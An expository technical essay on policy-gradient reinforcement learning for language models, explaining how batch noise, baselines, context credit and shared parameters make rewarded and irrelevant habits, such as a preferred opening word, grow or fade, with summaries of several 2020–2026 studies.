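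The *natural policy gradient* is a variant that measures step size by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. For a single logit, it divides the update by $p(1-p)$, which produces Wright–Fisher noise in the probability. With no baseline, each right answer after "Well" raises the logit by at least $\alpha$, however likely "Well" already is. If the model keeps writing "Well", the chance of "So" shrinks exponentially and the sum of all its future chances is finite, so the model may never write "So" again. The expected change in the logit is still zero, but the steps are no longer bounded, so the argument that the logit must swing endlessly fails.

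Published convergence results agree with this for the ordinary update in *bandits*, tasks with a single decision per episode. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, at any constant learning rate, the softmax policy-gradient method with probability 1 does not end up choosing only one action forever. An earlier analysis, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), assumes that no two actions have the same average reward, which excludes choices that do not affect reward.

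A theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. It states that when there are several equally good actions and one bad one, REINFORCE and GRPO will collapse onto a single good action with probability 1, given a small enough step size and no penalty for leaving the initial policy. While the bad action still has some probability, the more common good actions get a systematic advantage, so the choice among them isn't purely neutral.

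Their proof also has a gap that matters for irrelevant choices. Let $u$ be the amount by which the leading action's logit gains on a rival's in one update. The proof needs the average of $e^{-u}$ to be below 1, but its inequality is for the average of $e^{u}$. For an irrelevant choice, $u$ averages zero, so the average of $e^{-u}$ is at least 1. For example, if $u$ is equally likely to be $0.5$ or $-0.5$, the average is about 1.13. So the proof doesn't establish that an isolated irrelevant choice collapses permanently.

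Training details can change the long-run outcome too:

- If the sampler never picks tokens below some cutoff, an alternative that falls below it can disappear for good.
- If the algorithm keeps every probability above a fixed minimum, permanent fixation is impossible. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar note that the policy can then only concentrate near one solution.
- The penalty that GRPO usually adds for moving away from a reference model, called a KL penalty, pulls drifting choices back. In Rad and colleagues' equations, when the reward carries no information, the policy's resting point is exactly the reference value. Dang and colleagues similarly show that if REINFORCE with this penalty converges, the good actions keep their initial proportions.

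### Learning rate, group size and the stage of training

Quadrupling the batch size $B$ halves the typical random push. Halving the learning rate $\alpha$ also halves it, but the model then needs about twice as many updates to learn the same amount. Over $n$ updates, the systematic change in a useful logit is proportional to $\alpha n$, and the variance from noise is proportional to $\alpha^2 n / B$. For a fixed amount of learning, $\alpha n$ is constant, so the variance is proportional to $\alpha/B$. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates therefore halves the variance.

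The same ratio, $\alpha/B$, appears in a theorem by Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar. As the step size shrinks, their process approaches a noise-free path if $\alpha/B$ goes to zero and a Wright–Fisher process if $\alpha/B$ stays fixed. Taking several steps on one batch, as PPO does, acts like a larger step size rather than more data, because each step repeats the same accidental correlations and the pushes add up.

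These formulas are hard to use for predicting how a language model will change. In the examples, $\alpha$ is the step size for a separate logit, but in a network, the change in a logit also depends on the optimizer and on how many parameters affect it. The number of times a choice comes up in each response also matters. If a choice came up 100 times per response and its pushes all fell on one logit, it would have 100 times the variance and, at the settings above, would reach 90% after about 380 updates instead of 38,000.

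Rad and colleagues tested what happens when the reward contains no information. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with GRPO, using groups of eight and no KL penalty. In one condition, correct and incorrect programs each had a 50% chance of reward. After 1,410 steps, accuracy on held-out problems had risen by an average of 0.6 percentage points across five runs, compared with 8.0 points when the reward was accurate.

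This fits the zero-credit result and suggests that noise on this scale doesn't destroy a model's abilities. But it doesn't show that the policy didn't change. Random changes can cancel when averaged over problems and runs, and a model could pick up new habits of phrasing or formatting without solving any more or fewer problems.

Noise can also grow relative to the signal during training. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, define the noise-to-signal ratio as the variance of the estimated gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. They calculated it exactly for small control problems, with no baseline and with actions drawn from a bell curve around a chosen value. The ratio typically rose as the policy approached the best one, and in some cases it grew without limit, because the best policy in these problems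 has no randomness.

In one experiment, the task was to control a simple moving object over 30 time steps. Training with the exact gradient converged smoothly. Stochastic gradient descent and Adam, using gradients estimated from samples, made steady progress at first and then oscillated near the optimum. In another experiment, a single inaccurate step near the optimum made the policy collapse.

The same thing happens with a softmax. For the model that checks its arithmetic, a check raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%. With no baseline and one episode per update, the noise-to-signal ratio for the check rises from about 32 when the model checks half the time to about 680 when it checks 99% of the time. An irrelevant choice has no signal at any stage. As the model masters the useful choices, a growing part of each update is noise, and that noise also moves the irrelevant choices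 that are still evenly balanced.

### Why people see strengthening

On average, random drift neither raises nor lowers an action's logit. But strengthening is easier to notice than weakening. A phrase that has drifted from 10% to 99% appears in almost every response, while few people will notice that a phrase has drifted from 10% to 1%.

Suppose a model has 1,000 independent two-way choices, and in each one the less common option starts at 10%. Let each choice drift until that option reaches either 99% or 1%. Because the logit is a martingale, the chance of reaching 99% first depends only on the distances between the logits:

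$$\frac{-2.2 - (-4.6)}{4.6 - (-4.6)} \approx 0.26$$

So the model ends up choosing about 260 of the rare options almost every time and 740 almost never. A reader of its output would see about 260 new mannerisms, none of which helped it earn reward. With Wright–Fisher noise, there would be only about 92. In the logit model, the pull toward 50% raises the average probability of the rare options from 10% to about 27%. The common options fall from 90% to 73%, but it is harder to notice a common habit becoming somewhat less common.

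At the earlier settings, with $\alpha = 0.1$, groups of 16 and one occurrence per response, this example would take about 340,000 updates on average. In a run of a few thousand updates, drift alone would produce far weaker habits, unless the pushes were larger or the choice came up many times in each response.

The contrast is starker with more alternatives. If a model starts with ten equally good openers and drift leaves it with one, nine have become weaker and one has become stronger. Readers will see the remaining opener and look for a reason training favored it.

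Repeating the training with different random seeds can help distinguish drift from a systematic cause. If the habit came from drift, different runs should strengthen different openers, and an opener that starts at 10% should usually not become the most common. If the same initially rare opener becomes the most common in most runs, something other than batch noise is making it more likely.

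## What changes when there is no baseline?

The baseline strongly affects the size of each update, and therefore how fast the probability of an irrelevant action drifts. It also determines whether the update makes the sampled action more or less likely. If rewards are never negative and there is no baseline, an update can only make the sampled action more likely or leave its probability unchanged.

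In the "Well"/"So" example, with no baseline and a step size of 1, two right answers after "Well" raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.62 and then to 0.71. If the model had written "So" both times, "So" would have gained just as much. A wrong answer has a return of 0 and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so "Well" loses probability only when the model writes "So" and then answers correctly. With a baseline of 0.9, the same two right answers raise the probability of "Well" only to 0.51 and then to 0.52.

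Without a baseline, each individual update strengthens whatever the learner happened to do. But the expected update is the same with or without a baseline, so the expected credit for "Well" is still zero.

### How much noise a baseline removes

The variance of the random pushes on an irrelevant choice is proportional to the mean squared weight, which has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(G) + \big(\mathbb{E}[G]-b\big)^2$$

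The first part comes from variation in the return. The second comes from the distance between the baseline and the average return, so it disappears when the two are equal. In the example, the return has a variance of 0.09 and an average of 0.9. The mean squared weight is therefore $0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9$ without a baseline and 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9. Because of this tenfold reduction, the opener takes about ten times as many updates to drift into a habit of a given strength.

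The benefit grows as the model gets better at its task:

| Share of right answers | Mean squared weight, no baseline | Mean squared weight, baseline at the average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |

Without a baseline, the updates to irrelevant choices grow slightly as the model masters the task, whereas with one they shrink toward zero. Even when the model is always right and can learn nothing more from the reward, each episode still pushes up the probability of every choice in it at full strength.

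Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes training without a baseline much noisier. Suppose we add 10, so that a right answer earns 11 instead of 1 and a wrong one earns 10 instead of 0. The mean squared weight rises from 0.9 to about 119. A single right answer after "Well" then raises the probability of "Well" from 0.50 to 0.996, and a wrong answer would raise it to 0.993. Raising the baseline by the same constant would cancel the effect.

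*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* gives a similar account of what baselines do. In its analysis, the bound on the noise grows with the square of the range of the multiplier, and a baseline helps by shrinking that range. But a baseline hurt in one of its experiments, which had ten actions and started the best one at a probability of only 2% or 3%. A learner that used its average past reward as the baseline found the best action more slowly than a learner without one.

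The paper's explanation is that the learner spent most of its time on one inferior action, so the baseline was close to that action's reward. When the learner tried the best action, the advantage was small and the action gained little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline also reduces how much the best action loses each time the learner samples the inferior one. On average the two reductions cancel, so the difference must come from something other than the expected update.

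### Equal noise, opposite behavior

A baseline can also be too high. In the example, a baseline of 1.8 gives a mean squared weight of 0.9, the same as no baseline, because 0 and 1.8 are equally far from the average return. But with that baseline every advantage is negative, so even a right answer after "Well" lowers the probability of "Well" from 0.50 to 0.40.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) used pairs of baselines like this to separate the effect of a baseline from the effect of noise. The variance of the update is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value produce equally noisy updates. They called learning with the lower baseline *committal* because the agent tends to repeat whatever it has just done. Learning with the higher baseline is *non-committal* because the update usually makes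 the sampled action less likely, and the policy stays random for longer.

In their main experiment, an agent chose among three actions with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. It initially had about a 0.6% chance of choosing the best action, 12% for the second and 88% for the worst. It was trained with the natural policy gradient, with 15 runs for each baseline. When the baseline was 0.5 below the minimum-variance value, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. When the baseline was 0.5 above that value, every run ended on the best action.

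Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also settled on the second-best action, so minimizing variance wasn't the safest choice. Chung and colleagues proved that this has a positive probability of happening in this three-action problem, and that a baseline between 0.7 and 1, which makes updates noisier, leads to the best action with probability 1. With such a baseline, only the best action has a positive advantage, so sampling any action makes the best one more likely.

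Chung and colleagues tested the natural policy gradient on a problem with two actions, which gave rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of $-1$. This is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline, so the update makes the worse action more likely whenever the agent tries it. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The agent settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

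The results were less clear for the ordinary policy gradient. In the three-action problem, some runs with the low baseline had not found the best action by the end of training, even from a uniform start. The researchers also tested an agent in a grid of four rooms, with the most valuable goal in the farthest room. With the natural gradient, lower baselines reduced the policy's entropy faster and often led to worse returns. With the ordinary gradient, there was little difference at first between baselines of equal variance. When the researchers scaled the baselines to the size of the advantages, the higher ones kept the policy more random, but this lowered the returns.

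In these experiments the actions had different rewards, so a run could settle on the wrong one. No opener is wrong in the "Well"/"So" example, but the sign of the advantage still affects how a habit develops. Suppose the model already writes "Well" 99% of the time:

- Without a baseline, 89% of updates strengthen "Well" slightly, 10% leave it unchanged and about 1% weaken it. The rare losses are 99 times as large as the common gains.
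- With a baseline of 1.8, 99% of updates weaken "Well" slightly, and the other 1% strengthen it by much more.

Over a short stretch of training, a strong habit will usually get a little stronger without a baseline and a little weaker with the high baseline, even though the expected change in the logit is zero and the noise is the same in both cases. Comparing two nearby checkpoints from a run without a baseline will therefore usually show that its strongest habits have grown.

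With the ordinary gradient and a small step size, this difference mostly disappears over a long run, because the sum of many small updates depends almost entirely on their mean and variance. Chung and colleagues likewise found that small learning rates weakened the effect of the baseline. With the natural gradient, individual updates can be large. When "Well" has a probability of 99% and the step size is 1, a right answer after "Well" raises the logit by about 1, and a right answer after "So" lowers it by 100.

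### When a policy repeats one action forever

Chung and colleagues traced the failures to a loop in which updating on a sampled action makes the agent more likely to sample it again. They proved that when a single action is best, the natural gradient finds it with any bounded baseline, provided that a separate policy chooses the actions and keeps giving each of them enough probability. The update then has to correct for the difference between the two policies.

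Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced a measure of how strong this loop is. Suppose the algorithm samples action $a$ in every episode, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be its probability after $t$ episodes. The *committal rate* of the algorithm on that action is

$$\kappa(a) = \sup\Big\{k \ge 0 \,:\, \limsup_{t\to\infty}\; t^{k}\,\big[1-\pi_t(a)\big] < \infty\Big\}$$

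The rate is the power of $t$ at which the combined probability of all the other actions shrinks. If that probability shrinks like $1/t$, the rate is 1. If it shrinks exponentially, the rate is infinite, and if it never approaches zero, the rate is 0.

When the committal rate for $a$ is above 1, the probabilities of choosing another action at each step have a finite sum, so the agent may sample only $a$ forever. Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm can't be certain of reaching the best action if its committal rate on any worse action is above 1.

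Without a baseline, and assuming that all rewards are positive and free of noise, the rate is exactly 1 for the ordinary softmax policy gradient. It is infinite for the natural policy gradient, whose steps don't shrink as the probabilities of the other actions approach zero. A learner using the natural gradient therefore has some chance of settling permanently on any action with a positive reward, even the worst one.

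These calculations rely only on the reward being positive, so they also apply to actions that don't affect it. Suppose the model's answer is always right, the openers "Well" and "So" start at 50% each, and the step size is 1. With the natural gradient and no baseline, the chance that the model writes "Well" in every episode is about 41%. The chance for "So" is the same, so the model uses only one opener in about 82% of runs. With ordinary REINFORCE, the chance of writing "Well" in each of the first 10 episodes is about 7%, and in each of the first 100 it is about 0.6%. It keeps falling toward zero as the run gets longer.

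Mei and colleagues also proved a trade-off between speed and safety. If an algorithm has the same committal rate for the best action and some worse one, it can't both be certain to find the best action and have a chance of converging faster than $1/t$. They suggest this helps explain why methods related to the natural gradient, such as PPO, can give very different results with different random seeds. The argument is plausible, but the theorem covers small problems with noise-free rewards and doesn't account for PPO's clipping.

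A later paper by members of both groups, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), shows that using the policy's expected reward as a baseline makes the natural gradient converge to the best action with probability 1. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates. With the baseline, actions that are worse than average lose probability when the agent samples them, and no action's probability falls faster than about $1/t$. Reduced variance doesn't explain the convergence, because the variance of the natural gradient is unbounded with or without the baseline.

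This baseline also stops the natural gradient from making an irrelevant choice permanent. With a baseline of 0.9, a right answer after "Well" raises the logit of "Well", and a wrong answer lowers it nine times as much but occurs one-ninth as often. If the model keeps writing "Well", the logit therefore moves up and down with no average drift. The probability of "So" keeps recovering, and the model will eventually write it.

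The convergence theorem doesn't cover how irrelevant choices change in practice. For noisy rewards, it requires a step size proportional to the difference between the sampled action's average reward and the policy's average reward. This difference is zero for an irrelevant choice, so the theorem's algorithm would never update it. In real training the difference is unknown and the step size is positive, so noise in the reward still changes the probabilities of irrelevant choices, such as the opener.

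### Do the convergence theorems cover tied actions?

Bandit theory looks reassuring for the ordinary policy gradient. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* proves that, with a small constant step size and no baseline, the probability of the best action goes to 1. *Small steps no more* proves the same for any constant step size. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their logits as a weighted sum of features, which makes them somewhat more like neural networks.

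The first two papers assume that no two actions have the same average reward. The proof in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* shows that the expected gradient goes to zero, which without ties can happen only if the policy approaches a single action. If two actions are tied for best, the expected gradient is also zero for any mixture of the two. *Small steps no more* leaves the case of ties open but conjectures that the algorithm still works. One piece of evidence is that, with exact gradients, almost no starting point leads to a lasting mixture of tied actions.

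That evidence applies to problems that also include a worse action. When the only choice is between "Well" and "So", the exact gradient is zero everywhere, so following it leaves the probability of each unchanged.

The more recent *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies the algorithm without a baseline and allows any number of actions to tie for the highest reward, provided that at least one action is worse. It proves that if the step size is small enough, the algorithm's *regret*, the total reward it loses by not always choosing a best action, grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Lattimore also reports that other researchers found a flaw in the proof of the convergence rate in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, and that the corrected rate is probably somewhat slower.

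A bound on regret can't show whether a habit will form. Lattimore's proof tracks only the total probability of the best actions, not how that probability is divided among them. A policy that uses only one of two actions tied for best has the same regret as one that uses both equally. If all the actions are tied, the regret is zero whatever the policy does.

### Tied actions that compete with a worse one

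The presence of a worse action matters for more than the proofs. It gives the more common of two tied actions a systematic advantage, which *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* calls "self-reinforcing". If actions 1 and 2 both have an expected return of $c$, and each action in the softmax has its own logit, the expected change in the gap between their logits is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(z_1 - z_2)\big] = \alpha\,(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,(c - V)$$

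where $V$ is the policy's average return. If all the actions are tied, $c$ equals $V$ and the gap doesn't change on average. If some action is worse, $c$ is greater than $V$, and the more common of the tied actions pulls ahead. A baseline doesn't change this.

Suppose the model writes "Well" 50% of the time, "So" 30% of the time, and the bad opener, which breaks the required format and never earns a reward, 20% of the time. The average return is 0.72, so with a step size of 1 the gap between "Well" and "So" grows by $0.2 \times 0.18 = 0.036$ per update on average. The growth slows as the bad opener becomes rarer, but the total effect can be large. In a noise-free calculation with small steps, "Well" rises from 62.5% of the good openers to 90% by the time the bad opener has fallen to 0.1% of all openers.

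If the tied actions start out equally likely, noise determines which one becomes most likely. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can happen even with a group baseline. In a small artificial task, a policy trained with GRPO chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. The policy started out uniform, and training strengthened whichever correct output it happened to sample more often, until that output dominated.

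Lochab and colleagues also derive a formula in which the gap between two correct outputs always grows on average. But the formula assumes that the advantage of a correct output is a fixed positive number. In GRPO, that advantage is zero in any group whose outputs are all correct, so the effect fades as wrong outputs disappear.

Lattimore (2026) found a similar pattern without a baseline in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, which studies a continuous-time approximation of policy gradient. In the example, two actions are almost equally good and a larger number of others are much worse. As the bad actions lose probability, the algorithm effectively "picks a winner" between the two good ones at random. To avoid this, the step size must be no larger than roughly the square of the difference between the two good actions' rewards. The theorem assumes a unique best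 action, so it doesn't cover exact ties. But this limit shrinks to zero as the difference does, which suggests that no positive step size would prevent the problem in a tie.

At almost every position in a text, a language model could write a token that would ruin the response, so tied tokens do have worse alternatives. But a capable model usually gives those ruinous tokens very little probability at any one position, which makes both $c - V$ and the advantage of the more common token tiny.

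The effect would be larger if training adjusted whole responses separately. Lochab and colleagues give each way of solving a problem its own logit, so right and wrong solutions compete directly. In the yes/no question, with "Well" at 60% and right answers at 90%, this means each of the four combinations of opener and answer has its own logit. With a step size of 1, the expected update raises the total probability of "Well" by about 0.35 percentage points, even though the opener doesn't affect the answer. When the opener has its own logit, as in the earlier examples, the expected change in that logit is zero. A language model chooses one token at a time but computes all its logits from the same parameters, so neither description fits it exactly.

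## How does credit for a useful action reach a useless one?

Batch noise disappears if the update averages over enough episodes. But there are two ways a useless action can gain probability even under the exact expected update. If the model's later choices depend on the action, the action receives credit of its own. If the action shares parameters with a useful one, an update that strengthens the useful action can strengthen both.

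### Credit through context

A language model reads its own opener before it answers. Suppose it is right 95% of the time after "Well" and 85% of the time after "So", perhaps because the careful solutions in its earlier training text more often began with "Well". If the model writes each opener half the time and the step size is 1, the expected change in the logit of "Well" is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.95 - 0.85) = 0.025$$

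Neither a larger batch nor a baseline removes this credit. "Well" receives it because replacing "Well" with "So" would make this model answer worse. If "Well" were only correlated with success, it would receive no credit.

If the 10-point gap lasted, a noise-free run with a step size of 0.1 would raise "Well" from 50% to 90% in about 1,300 updates. In the earlier GRPO example with the same step size, random drift took about 38,000 updates.

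Now suppose the model learns to answer correctly 95% of the time after either opener. With "Well" at 90%, its expected change is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (0.95 - 0.95) = 0$$

"Well" has become irrelevant in the strict sense and gets no further credit, but the model keeps writing it nine times out of ten.

The strength of the habit depends on how fast the gap closes. Suppose the answer has its own logit after each opener, and training adjusts these two logits together with the opener's. In a noise-free calculation from the same starting point, "Well" has reached only about 63% by the time the gap has shrunk from 10 points to about 1.5. "Well" always keeps a small advantage, because the model writes "So" less often and therefore gets less training on answering after it.

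One can measure context credit by having the model finish the same response many times from just before a token and many times from just after it. The difference in success rates is the token's value. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Qwen math models during GRPO training. In both right and wrong responses, tokens that an update had made more likely were worth more on average than tokens it had made less likely. The average difference was on the order of thousandths, but in the direction the theory predicts.

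Training can't simply block this kind of credit, because it is how a model learns to reason. The accuracy reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended only on the final answer. A line of algebra could increase the chance of that reward only by improving the later tokens, which is also how "Well" gets its credit in the example.

### How an update for one action moves another

Let $g_i$ be the score of action $i$. When the agent takes action $j$ with advantage $A_j$, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

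$$\Delta\theta = \alpha A_j\, g_j$$

For a small step, the change in any quantity is its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters. The log-probability of action $i$ therefore changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(i) \approx g_i \cdot \Delta\theta = \alpha\, A_j\, (g_i \cdot g_j)$$

An update on action $j$ changes the log-probability of action $i$ by approximately the step size times the advantage of $j$ times the inner product of the two actions' scores. An action's score is the gradient of its log-probability, and the inner product is the sum of the two scores' parameter-by-parameter products. Strengthening $j$ also strengthens $i$ if the inner product is positive, and weakens $i$ if it is negative. The inner product is zero if the two actions occur in different states and depend on separate parameters.

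Each of the many actions in a batch contributes a term like this. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes the change in a model's output as a weighted sum of contributions from individual training samples. The zero-credit proof covers only one part of that sum, the action's own score term.

### A policy with two parameters

Consider a model that makes two choices in each episode: whether to check its arithmetic, and whether to open its final answer with "Well" or "So". As in the earlier example, a check raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%. The opener has no effect, and the answer doesn't depend on it. The model has only two parameters, and it computes its two logits as

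$$z_{\text{check}} = \theta_1, \qquad z_{\text{Well}} = 0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_2$$

Each choice's coefficients are its *features*, $(1, 0)$ for the check and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "Well". Both vectors have length 1, and their inner product is 0.6. The parameters start at zero, so the model initially makes each choice half the time.

With a step size of 1, the check's score term contributes an expected update of $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$ along $(1, 0)$. The opener's score term contributes $0.25 \times 0 = 0$ along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The total update, $(0.075, 0)$, raises the logit of the check by 0.075 and the logit of "Well" by $0.6 \times 0.075 = 0.045$.

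The expected update never changes $\theta_2$, so the logit of "Well" stays at 0.6 times the logit of the check throughout training. The table shows the result for three overlaps between the features.

| Overlap of "Well" with the check | "Well" when the model checks 90% of the time | "Well" when the model checks 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 79% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.6 | 21% | 6% |

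These figures come from the expected update, so a larger batch or a baseline would not change them. Deleting the opener's own term from the update would not change them either, because that term is zero on average.

Every run from the same starting model would favor the same opener, as it would with context credit but not with random drift.

The natural policy gradient would leave "Well" at 50% in this example, because it corrects for the overlap between features as long as the parameters can still change the two choices separately. Sharing parameters therefore leads to spillover under the ordinary gradient, but does not make it unavoidable.

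### Pushes between words and between solutions

A language model has billions of parameters, but its last layer works much like the two-parameter policy. It computes each logit from a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. Cheng and colleagues use this layer to approximate the inner product for two tokens. It is the inner product of the two hidden states, multiplied by a factor that depends on the output probabilities. If both positions contain the same token, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the factor is

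$$(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)$$

This factor is 0.25 if the model gives the token a probability of 50% in both places, and only 0.0001 if it gives 99%. For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero. So most of the spillover occurs between uncertain uses of the same word in similar contexts. For example, if "Wait" is useful before a real correction, it could also become more common where there is nothing to correct.

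Cheng and colleagues tested this by removing selected tokens from an update and measuring the effect on another token's probability. Randomly selected tokens had raised that probability in about 50% of cases, as expected by chance. Low-confidence occurrences of the same word had raised it in 75% of cases.

Spillover was also large compared with each token's own push. In ordinary GRPO training, nearly half of all tokens moved opposite to the direction their response's advantage would suggest. This mostly stopped when the researchers trained only on right responses. They argue that the pushes from right and wrong responses largely cancel for words that appear in both, which leaves more of the update for words specific to right responses.

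They also found that training only on right responses put much more of its reinforcement on template and formatting tokens than GRPO did. This is weaker evidence that filler receives credit on average, because the researchers measured the changes on tokens from the batch itself. With rewards of 1 and 0, dropping the wrong responses amounts to training without a baseline, and such an update mostly strengthens the batch's tokens whether they helped or not.

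The same inner product can be computed between whole solutions. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) call this the trajectory coupling kernel in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They took correct solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and had another language model label the method each solution used. Pairs of solutions to the same problem had substantially more positive coupling when they used the same method, and weak or negative coupling when they used different methods.

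So rewarding one solution tends to strengthen others like it, including any stock phrases that come with the method. But two solutions that use the same method probably also share more of their wording, and Cheng and colleagues found most of the coupling between identical words. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the words.

Huang and colleagues use this coupling to explain why accuracy sometimes drops suddenly late in GRPO training. They define a *strategy* as a group of solutions that strengthen one another and respond similarly to updates on other solutions. They prove that training puts most of the probability on a single strategy, under assumptions about the learning rate and response length. They argue that a model needs several strategies to stay accurate.

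Their remedy is to prompt the model with four methods per problem and penalize uneven growth among them. With this remedy, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. Adding the prompts to GRPO without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%. So balancing the methods seems to matter, although this doesn't prove that coupling caused the original drop.

### When pushes from many tasks add up

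In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give the clearest evidence that spillover can change a language model's behavior. They trained models to judge whether short Python programs contain a bug. The model could answer "correct", which always earned a fixed reward, or "buggy" with a counterexample, which earned a reward only if the counterexample worked.

Before this training, they measured how far an update on correct programs would move the model's verdicts on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. A ratio of 1 means that the verdicts on the two classes move together, as though one shared bias controlled both. The ratio was 0.89 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.99 for Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters). On a similar task about logical derivations, it was 1.03 for a Qwen2.5-3B model.

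The reward for counterexamples was then raised until the average reward for an attempt was three times that for answering "correct". Within 40 steps, the share of correct programs that the models called correct fell from 80% to 13% for Qwen and from 74% to 30% for Phi, even though answering "buggy" on a correct program was never rewarded. When the average reward for an attempt was only twice as high, both models ended up calling nearly 80% of correct programs correct.

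In another run, the Qwen model trained only on buggy programs, so any change in how it judged correct programs came from spillover. By step 30 it called none of the correct programs correct. Each of these settings had only one run per model, but the changes are far too large to be ordinary batch noise.

Small overlaps with many tasks can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model learns 100 useful choices, one for each of 100 problems. Their features don't overlap with one another, but each has an overlap of 0.05 with "Well". Learning each choice slightly raises the logit of "Well", so at the start of training that logit rises five times as fast as the logit of any one useful choice.

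Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyzes this effect for models that train without an answer key and reward themselves for agreeing with their own majority vote. In Ding's basic model, the logit for problem $i$ is

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, all the problems share $v$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the sharing. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects the signal from every problem. A chance imbalance in $v$ can therefore grow until the model gives the same answer to everything. In simulations, stronger sharing made this happen with far fewer problems. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the number of problems at which about half the runs collapsed fell from 5,750 to 60.

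Ding also tested a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, though not a pretrained language model. Its task was to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. In runs that collapsed, it gave the same answer for every input, so its answers were perfectly consistent but its accuracy fell to chance.

One version of the network never collapsed. It subtracted its output for the swapped groups from its output for the original ones, which cancels any shift in output that is the same for all inputs. Adding a shared bias brought the collapse back, and nearly every run collapsed once the bias made an update on one problem affect other problems as strongly as it affected that problem itself.

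This is good evidence that the shared direction caused the collapse. But a majority-vote reward reinforces the model's own errors, which a correct answer key would discourage. The outcome was also hard to predict from the network's initial couplings. Ding's best prediction was on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk, partly because the couplings changed during training.

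In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested sharing in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, they deliberately set the grader to accept one particular wrong answer as well as the right one, so choosing between the two did not affect the reward. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the exact expected update instead of estimating it from samples.

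They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted answers. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share after training averaged 16% across ten runs, ranging from 2% to 56%. Tripling the learning rate in that condition made the share rise in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

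On any one problem, the grader accepted the same number of answers in all conditions, so the difference had to come from the other problems. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the network for each problem. Each time the number of problems with the same wrong answer doubled, the share of wrong answers rose by 2.1 percentage points with a shared network but only 0.2 points with separate copies. Batch noise can't explain the difference because the updates were exact. The experiment is small, but it isolates the effect of shared parameters better than any of the language-model studies.

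### When spillover helps and when it hurts

The two-parameter example works the same way if the second action is useful. Suppose the check applies to addition problems, and the second logit controls whether the model checks its subtraction rather than "Well". Training on addition alone would then raise checking on subtraction from 50% to 94%. This is generalization, and it arises in the same way as the spread of a useless habit, because both depend only on the overlap.

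Some problems may be hard to learn without such help. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines math problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy improved on 26% of these problems in all three training runs. On another 30%, accuracy stayed below 10% in every run, even though the model sometimes solved them and received the reward.

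The gradients of the problems that stayed hard were much less similar to those of the other problems. The gap remained even when every problem had the same number of correct responses in each batch. This suggests that successful learning often relies on updates from similar problems. But correct answers to the problems that stayed hard also came with faulty reasoning more often, so a lack of spillover from other problems may not be the only reason they stayed hard.

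Sharing can also remove errors. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a wrong answer accepted on only one problem usually lost probability, because rejections on other problems lowered its probability on every problem. Ding's theory also includes a protective form of coupling, in which becoming more confident about one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to others. With enough of this coupling, the simulated models didn't collapse at any training-set size Ding tried.

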